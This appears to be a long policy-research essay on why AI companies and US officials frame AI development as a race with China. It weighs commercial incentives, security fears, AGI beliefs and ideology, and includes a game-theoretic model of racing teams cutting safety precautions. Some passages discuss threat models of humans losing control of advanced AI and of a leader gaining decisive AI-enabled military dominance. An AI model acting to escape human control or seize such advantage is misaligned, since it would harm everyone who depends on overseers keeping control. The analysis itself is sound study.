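Nvidia's position is easier to attribute to money because the company changes its pitch for different audiences. It tells Washington that America wins when the world uses American technology. To other governments, it promotes "sovereign AI", a term it coined for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. AI Now describes this as a way to find more customers. A country can buy Nvidia's chips for its own data centres, so promising it independence doesn't strictly contradict promising Washington American leadership, and both pitches lead to more chip sales.

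If Nvidia and Anthropic swapped businesses, Nvidia would probably change its position on export controls, but it is much less clear that Anthropic would. The comparison therefore supports the view that commercial interests explain what companies ask for, more strongly for Nvidia than for Anthropic. Both companies talk about winning even though their interests in chip exports are nearly opposite, which suggests that this language comes from the officials they both have to persuade.

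### AI Now's "AI Arms Race 2.0"

According to AI Now, companies have used the race with China since the mid-2010s mainly to resist regulation. In what it calls "AI arms race 2.0", governments also support the leading companies through investment, subsidies and export controls, on the grounds that the companies' success is in the national interest.

AI Now argues that framing AI development as a race with China brings American AI companies support from their own government, and possibly from other countries that want to keep up. It also lets the companies describe attempts to hold them accountable as harmful to the nation. They may even come to seem too strategically important to fail, in which case a government might rescue them if they ran out of money. Such a rescue is hypothetical, but it would be especially valuable to companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars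 on computing.

Some of the evidence fits the commercial explanation well. AI Now notes that OpenAI has threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government doesn't give it enough support. A company that cared above all about America winning would be unlikely to threaten to leave, although companies often make threats in negotiations they don't intend to carry out. AI Now also points out that the Biden administration attached some conditions to its support and that Trump then removed those conditions.

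Other evidence fits less well. President Biden rejected the antitrust version of the argument in a July 2021 executive order, which said that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition, not domestic monopolies. So officials can share the worry about China and still refuse what companies ask for when they cite it.

Race rhetoric has also hurt some companies. AI Now calls it a "double-edged sword" because export controls closed a huge market to chipmakers and angered Nvidia and Oracle. The Internet Governance Project adds that once officials connect AI with national security, they may want to review and license American AI too. Both points weaken the idea that the industry as a whole keeps using the framing because it benefits. Individual companies can still profit from it, even if the resulting policies hurt others.

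### Sincere speakers and willing listeners

Some executives almost certainly believe what they say. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Karp has described Palantir's mission in terms of Western dominance for years, to investors as well as officials. In early 2025, he told investors that the company was dedicated to serving the West and that its products were meant to scare enemies "and, on occasion, kill them". These statements are consistent with sincere belief, but Palantir's investors also profit when governments buy its software, so he wasn't giving anything up by making them.

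Companies may also cite China because it helps them get what they ask for. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, even companies that had thought little about China would have a reason to mention it.

Senators from both parties use this language themselves, and they didn't need AI companies to tell them why China might worry voters. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A few months earlier, after DeepSeek released R1, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik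 moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, likewise attributes the framing largely to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It describes government officials and policy experts as the main people who do this, but also reports critics' view that the narrative promotes commercial interests.

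Officials and industry are hard to separate cleanly, however. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI providers. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Transformer describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became Trump's chief science adviser. Such people may respond to an argument about China as officials, but they may also have brought the argument with them from industry.

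Companies and officials could therefore reinforce each other, in the kind of feedback loop that Elster thought a functional explanation needs. The defence contracts are the clearest candidate for such a loop, though the Pentagon might have bought the same products anyway. Biden's competition order and the 2026 elections suggest that citing a race does not reliably bring a reward.

Companies' use of race rhetoric may also be temporary. Liu and Widder wrote in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue talks about AI at a summit in Shenzhen. If American officials come to want an agreement with China more than a victory over it, companies that mention the race only to please those officials will have a reason to stop.

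## How much does national security explain?

Governments may want to describe AI development as a race for reasons unrelated to profit. Part of a defence official's job is to worry about what a rival might build, and politicians who want money or new powers need a reason other politicians will accept. On this account, companies that warn about China are mostly repeating what Washington already believed.

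### How fear of a rival produces race talk

In a security dilemma, two states would both be content to hold back, but neither can be sure that the other will. Each arms itself as a precaution, the other takes this as a sign of hostile plans, and both end up less safe.

The table gives one state's view of the four possible outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. The numbers are only illustrative.

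| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival races is q, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. Holding back is therefore better only if q is below one third. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0, holding back is better only if q is below 1 in 13, or about 8%. So a state that would prefer mutual restraint may race on a fairly slight suspicion that its rival will, if it thinks losing would be terrible.

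Governments' suspicions about each other's AI are hard to settle because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. An official with these suspicions would probably describe AI as a race even if no company stood to gain.

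Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed in the 1990s, holds that presenting an issue as a threat to survival succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real. A race suits this kind of claim because it has an enemy, a reason to hurry and a penalty for losing. The speaker may gain a bigger budget, more authority or votes, so self-interest matters here too, but it is political rather than commercial.

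If the security dilemma produces race talk, the talk should respond to signs of what China is doing. If securitisation produces it, the talk should follow what officials want to do at home and come with unusual government powers.

### From China's plan to the chip controls

China's July 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030, immediately caught the attention of American technology and defence circles, according to Transformer. Some of those who reacted had a commercial interest. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They considered the technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

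But American policy towards China was already hardening, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the change. Presidents from Nixon onwards had tried to draw China into the international order through trade, and Obama's Trans-Pacific Partnership was a tougher version of the same approach. Trump withdrew from the partnership in January 2017, and later that year his National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, which no earlier strategy had done. Tariffs followed, and then a defence law that barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The same AI plan would probably have caused much less alarm if China had published it ten years earlier.

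The same defence law created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so Congress was already treating AI as a security problem before the commission advised it. However, technology companies had been warning legislators about China by then.

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, whose fifteen members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Others came from government and research, including the vice-chairman, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence.

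Some of the recommendations in the commission's 2021 report, such as closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, would clearly help the four companies whose executives sat on it. The report also recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, which could reduce sales for American manufacturers, but none of the four companies made such equipment.

The Biden administration went further in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips as well as the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out surveillance. Officials also argued that civilian sales were unsafe because the Chinese government deliberately shares civilian technology with its military.

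Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim a few weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but for technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". This race framing is hard to explain by the industry's profits, because Sullivan was an official with no AI product to sell and the policy that followed cost American chipmakers sales in one of their largest markets.

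Even so, the policy had links to people in and around the industry. Sullivan was speaking at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House's science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also served on the commission. CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million. The officials therefore weren't forming their views in isolation, though this doesn't make the controls a favour to AI companies.

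### What Biden's officials told Axios

According to Transformer, Axios reported in January 2025 that "every background conversation" its reporters had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The reporters concluded that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

The officials' bluntness in private is some evidence of sincerity, but officials who speak on background expect reporters to publish the substance without their names, and these officials were about to leave office and had a record to defend. Biden also said much the same in public that week, in a farewell address that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes. He insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, while warning that AI could create new threats without safeguards. The chip controls are better evidence of sincerity than the interviews, because the officials introduced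 them despite the costs to American business.

### The 2025 Action Plan

Trump kept the goal of beating China but changed how the government pursued it. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, and in July his administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its main proposals were to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and have the government buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon.

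In securitisation, a threat to survival usually persuades people to accept more government control, such as secrecy, compulsory inspection or rationing, but the plan used the threat mainly to justify less control. AI companies had asked for much of this, so the plan's contents fit a commercial explanation fairly well, even if the people who wrote it sincerely believed that freeing the companies would make the country safer.

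*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that giving up safety rules will make a country more secure by helping it lead in AI. The article argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: a lead in AI will last, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and going faster without them makes a country more secure. The first looks particularly weak, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A government that gave up safety rules for a lead might soon lose that lead too.

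The article nevertheless argues that national security concerns, "and not only commercial interests", are central to the framing. Its main evidence is officials' statements. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. He also warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance may have cared about both, but the speech can't show which mattered more to him.

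Other politicians drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched an effort in 2023 to write American rules for AI, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Democrats have generally argued that well-designed safeguards would help the United States lead. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the country would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Both parties were concerned about China, so something else must explain why some politicians took that concern as an argument for deregulation.

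Not all security specialists favour racing either. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could make the United States less secure because China might win it, people might lose control of the AI, or the race might start a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike first, especially if it saw signs that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it is already the most likely cause of one between the two countries and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

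The security dilemma gives governments as much reason to seek inspections and treaties as to seek victory. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other but still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Fear of China can therefore explain why officials pay attention to Chinese AI, but not why they so often talk about winning.

Race talk can also make it more reasonable to fear that China is racing. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the group she was with that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. If those people lose influence in Beijing, American officials will have more evidence that China is racing.

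### Chip sales after 2025

Security officials and technology companies usually want the same things from AI policy, so it is hard to tell whose wishes matter. Chip exports are a useful test because the two groups' interests conflict there.

In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied Trump in person, and that summer Trump let the company resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the sales by saying Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark offended Chinese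 officials, who told developers not to buy the chips.

Phenomenal World describes those who wanted to keep the controls as true believers in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, and those who wanted to sell as business leaders. This division is a little too neat, since keeping a rival dependent on one's own technology is also a recognised security strategy. But the argument for dependence had existed for years, and Trump acted on it after a chipmaker asked him to. The administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

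The US government then partly tightened its controls again. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The earlier controls had left a large gap, because Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The rule puts some of Nvidia's sales at risk, although the same administration had given way to the company a year earlier. It may also help American AI developers, because their Chinese competitors will find it harder to rent computers.

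So neither side reliably gets the policy it wants. The administration described AI development as a race both when it loosened the controls and when it tightened them, which suggests that race rhetoric has become a standard way to justify policy towards China, whatever the policy is.

### Officials from industry

The two explanations are harder to separate because some officials have ties to technology companies and their investors. Transformer lists the connections of Trump's appointees. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, advised Palantir's chief executive. Vance once worked for Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign.

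These connections don't show that commercial interests came first, since Trump may have hired investors who already shared his views about China. In 2023, Helberg also founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together people from technology and defence. By then, both parties in Washington had been hostile to China for several years.

Companies have also moved towards the government's position. Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons. In early 2025 it dropped the promise and announced that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google may have changed its view of world affairs, but it may also have had a commercial motive, since its competitors had been winning defence work.

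Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases, studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. These groups had better information than everyone else and a narrow interest in competitive policies. The comparison is useful because it applies even to officials who sincerely fear China, since much of what they know about AI may come from people who profit from that fear. AI companies are well placed to influence officials this way because they understand their own models far better than the government does.

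This would make security the motive and money part of the cause. It also makes the causes hard to measure separately, because asking officials what they believe would reveal only their motive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with one of the AI companies that had argued most consistently for beating China. On 26 February, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that using AI to defend democracies, including the United States, had "existential importance". He noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

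Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Anthropic said it otherwise left operational decisions to the military.

The Pentagon publicly denied that it intended to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the dispute was therefore about who would set the limits. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the terms, but Anthropic refused.

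On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) report in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. A few days later Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had never done this to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because officials were treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

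Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

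On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions didn't matter under this law, according to Bot Mutiny. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

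The ruling still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

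Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms makes it unlikely that the company talks about autocratic rivals only to win defence contracts. Its Pentagon contract was small for a company of its size, but it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could presumably have avoided that loss by accepting the terms. The talk may still serve its other interests, such as tighter export controls, and the refusal may have appealed to customers and recruits who care about safety.

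The government's behaviour is harder to explain as part of a race with China. It gave up one of the best American models while insisting that the country had to stay ahead. Officials who thought every month of the lead was decisive would surely have hesitated. The Pentagon had a plausible reason, since an army shouldn't rely on a supplier that might refuse it at a bad moment. But that is a reason to want control over AI companies, and it would apply equally if China had no AI.

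Other technology companies may have noticed the ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls it troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that it creates uncertainty for contractors. Companies that describe AI as vital to national security have given the government a reason to tell them what to do with it.

### Where security explains more than money

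National security explains the choice of China as the rival better than commercial incentives do. American AI companies lose far more business to each other than to Chinese developers, so a speaker thinking only about sales would mostly talk about American competitors. Companies do this with investors, but they talk about China mainly in Washington, where officials already feared it. Language about survival and defeat also makes more sense as a response to the threat of war than to competition for market share.

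Financial incentives can't easily explain why race rhetoric continued from Biden to Trump. The two administrations had different allies in industry and opposite views on chip exports, and hostility to China was one of the few things they shared. Financial incentives also can't easily explain why governments have repeatedly imposed costs on Nvidia, one of the biggest beneficiaries of AI spending.

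The timing only partly supports the national security explanation. China's plan and the new American strategy both date from 2017, two years after the peak in CSET's figures for AI news, though foreign policy writers may already have been taking a harder tone. Security concerns clearly didn't cause the race between companies, since OpenAI's founders worried about Google without any government asking them to.

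Security is also a poor explanation for the policies companies want in response to the race. A threat from China doesn't in itself require free use of copyrighted material or a ban on state safety laws, and a government worried about China might just as easily have put AI companies under strict supervision.

National security also doesn't explain why people talk about the AI race as something a country can win for good. Cold War officials talked about deterrence and the balance of power because they expected the rivalry to continue whoever was ahead. Someone who thinks one country could permanently win an AI race has to believe something unusual about AI itself.

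## How much do beliefs about AGI and political ideology explain?

The idea that somebody could win at AI permanently is much older than the AI industry. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that could improve its own design would soon leave human intelligence far behind. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces how the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea. By 1993 Vinge was arguing that the advantages of such machines were so great that banning them would only ensure that someone else got them first.

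The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought that whether the leading project gained one would depend largely on how quickly AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had properly started. If the change took years, several projects would probably reach that level at about the same time.

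### Why a small lead might be decisive

The argument for racing has six steps:

1. AGI will arrive soon.
2. It will take over AI research, so progress will speed up.
3. A small lead will therefore turn into a large one.
4. The leader will be able to turn better AI into military and economic power that nobody can resist.
5. The leader will be able to control what it has built.
6. If the leader holds back, others will build it anyway, and some of them would use it much worse.

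Anyone who accepts all six has a strong reason to want to come first, even without a financial stake. This reasoning gives the race an end point, which ordinary commercial competition lacks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls a similar chain of reasoning the "dominance doctrine".

There is now decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks. By October 2026 they were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI-assisted research, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a report from Tencent's technology news desk.

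Faster research can widen a developer's lead in capability without lengthening it in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable. The follower is still only three months behind in each case. For the lead to be decisive, the leader has to do something irreversible in those three months or find a way to hold the follower back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who became an investor, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If the follower can copy the leader's methods, the lead may shrink instead, as the gap between American and Chinese models did.

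The claim about military power is the hardest to check. *The three main doctrines* lists the technologies its believers have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, vast swarms of drones, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence useless. All of these would have to work the first time against a country with nuclear weapons, and the country using them would have to be confident of that in advance.

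Believing that AGI is near and will be enormously powerful is not enough to make someone call for a race. People who share that belief can come to opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether humans could control AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful but thinks that humans would lose control of it, in which case coming first would be worth nothing. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI wants an international "off switch" and either a halt to AI development or strict regulation of it. Bostrom worried that a race would make developers careless, and he recommended collaboration.

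### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of that worry a year before Bostrom's book came out. In the model, *n* teams each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

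Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and it would then face an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The table gives the results for μ = 1. The last column comes from another version of the model, in which every team knows the others' capabilities.

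| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows capabilities | Chance of disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing more about rivals' progress increases the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The risk is lower when μ is high, meaning that skill matters more than recklessness.

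Money and ideology both enter this model through enmity, *e*. A company might dread a rival's success because it would lose its market, and a government might dread it because it expects tyranny. If they dread it equally, they take the same risks, so their conduct doesn't show which motive they have. In the model, rhetoric that persuades people that losing would be a catastrophe raises *e*, and with it the chance of disaster, whatever the rhetoric's cause.

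Armstrong and colleagues warned against an AI race in their 2013 paper and recommended that teams merge, build trust or agree on common aims, so that they would have less reason to compete. Hardly any investor cared about the question at the time. An Oxford research institute published the paper, and Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. But they assumed that the first AI would be transformative, so their model can't support that claim. It only works out what teams would do if they believed it.

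### Better us than someone less careful

Some people who fear powerful AI have decided to build it anyway. They reason that somebody will build it soon whatever they do, that they would be more careful than others, and that they can influence the outcome only if they are among the leading developers. Anthropic reasoned this way when it gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI's founders had said much the same about Google.

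The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how one more competitor affects the others. In the 2013 model, with maximum enmity, μ = 2 and three teams that don't know each other's capabilities, each team takes two thirds of the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 33%. Suppose a fourth team joins because it wants the outcome to be safer. If it insists on complete precautions and the others carry on as before, it wins about 12% of the time and the overall risk falls to 29%. If it gradually adopts its competitors' standards to keep up, all four end up taking half the possible precautions and the risk rises to 50%.

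A careful newcomer reduces the danger a little if it stays careful and increases it a lot if it doesn't. It also has a strong reason to relax its standards, because at 12% it wins only about half as often as it would if it behaved like everyone else.

Dario Amodei's answer is the "race to the top". If other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices, then precautions in the model would no longer be purely a handicap, and a careful entrant could make its rivals more careful too. There is some evidence that practices spread. OpenAI set out its own approach a month after Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and *The three main doctrines* notes that both treat biological and cyber weapons as red lines. But the British government had asked AI companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government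 rather than to Anthropic. Competition can also make companies less careful, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about the good powerful AI could do, such as curing diseases. He proposed an "entente strategy", which Transformer says he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organisation. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if those countries became liberal democracies, while keeping a superior AI-equipped military in reserve. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

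This is race rhetoric on behalf of a coalition, and it depends on most of the six steps. It also risks provoking a rival to strike first, a danger that Rendall and colleagues described. Amodei might answer that authoritarian governments would be just as dangerous if nobody planned to defeat them permanently, but that is a judgement about those governments that facts about AI don't settle.

For someone who accepts the "better us" argument, making money becomes almost a duty. A company can't influence the most advanced AI without building it, which takes billions of dollars, and investors want revenue in return. A sincere believer and someone who only wanted to get rich would therefore both raise capital, sign long contracts for computing and warn about less careful rivals. They should behave differently when being cautious would mean losing the lead, but even then the believer has an excuse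 not to be cautious, because a company that falls behind would lose its influence.

### Ideologies that don't need AGI

Some people use race rhetoric without believing that AGI is imminent. Transformer reported that Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration he worked for described AI development as a race.

Accelerationists want technology to develop as fast as possible because they expect it to solve most of humanity's problems. The investor Marc Andreessen is one of the best known. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which describes a "techno-capital machine" in which intelligence, energy and abundance keep increasing one another. Andreessen wrote, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," and he treats entrepreneurs as moving society forward and regulators as an obstacle.

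That is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't by itself imply a race, because growth of this kind has no finish line and the manifesto's main enemy, in Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, is stagnation rather than a foreign country. Andreessen presented China as the threat in a different essay, written against AI safety regulation, where he claimed that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who wants growth and free markets could sincerely fear a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, but Andreessen used the threat to argue against rules that might have cost his firm's start-ups money. His ideology explains why he dislikes regulation in general, but he probably mentioned China because of the audience he had to persuade.

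Technological nationalists believe that a country's technology companies should serve its power in the world. Alex Karp of Palantir, the clearest example, wants America to "dominate and set the rule of law" in AI. His chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China" and in "an AI arms race", as Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*. To hold this view, someone only has to believe that their country has a powerful enemy and that AI is a useful weapon. The view also suits Palantir's business, so we can't tell from Sankar's words, or from Karp's to investors, whether belief or profit matters more.

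Ideas about race and civilisation may also affect which rivals people fear. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China draws on the older idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which the West and the East are separate cultures bound to oppose each other. This makes cooperation seem naive before anyone has tried it. McInerney argues that such talk also draws on the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear that Asian people would overrun or control the West, and on "techno-Orientalism", which imagines Asia as advanced but threatening. Povolny found similar language after DeepSeek released R1, when some American commentators described a battle over the future of human progress in which the Chinese had to be defeated.

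Japan's place in the 1980s race gives this argument some support. Japan was an American ally, so military fear can hardly explain why DARPA's director presented the Japanese as "arch-enemies". But Japanese companies had taken markets from American carmakers and chipmakers, which is enough to explain much of the alarm. DARPA also used the Soviet Union as its rival when it wanted a military argument, and that argument worked without any fear of Asia. McInerney's account seems most useful for explaining the tone of race rhetoric and how readily people accept it. It is less useful for explaining the timing, because these prejudices are much older than AI and haven't risen and fallen with talk of an AI race.

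### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner is a harder case than Andreessen or Karp because he published his belief in full before he had a business that depended on it. He had worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2023 he joined the OpenAI team working on how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder, he replied that he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier pointed out gaps in the company's security.

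In "Situational Awareness", published that June, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged America to spend trillions on computing and electricity to beat China. He didn't want the race to end in war. He wrote that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

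His fund made its first regulatory filing on 23 September 2024 and its first sale on 1 November, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a compilation of its filings. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Fortune (2025) called the fund "the financial-market expression" of faith that AGI was coming soon.

The fund then grew quickly, reporting $9.3 billion in assets by March 2026. The Decoder, citing CNBC, puts its peak at $45 billion, while the Financial Times gave a figure of more than $20 billion, perhaps because the two counted borrowed money differently. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when AI shares fell, banks demanded their money back, and it had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount.

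The latest reported size is more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* of 19 November 2026.

Five days later, Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages. He reported that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter and predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). 晓静 adds that Aschenbrenner expects roughly as much progress in 2027 alone as in the previous three years.

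Aschenbrenner had a commercial reason to repeat his forecast after such a loss, whether or not he believed it. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, he is considering raising more money in 2027, and a manager in that position can hardly tell investors that the central idea was wrong. The borrowing is better evidence of conviction, because someone who privately doubted that AI would become enormously valuable would have been very unlikely to borrow heavily to bet on it.

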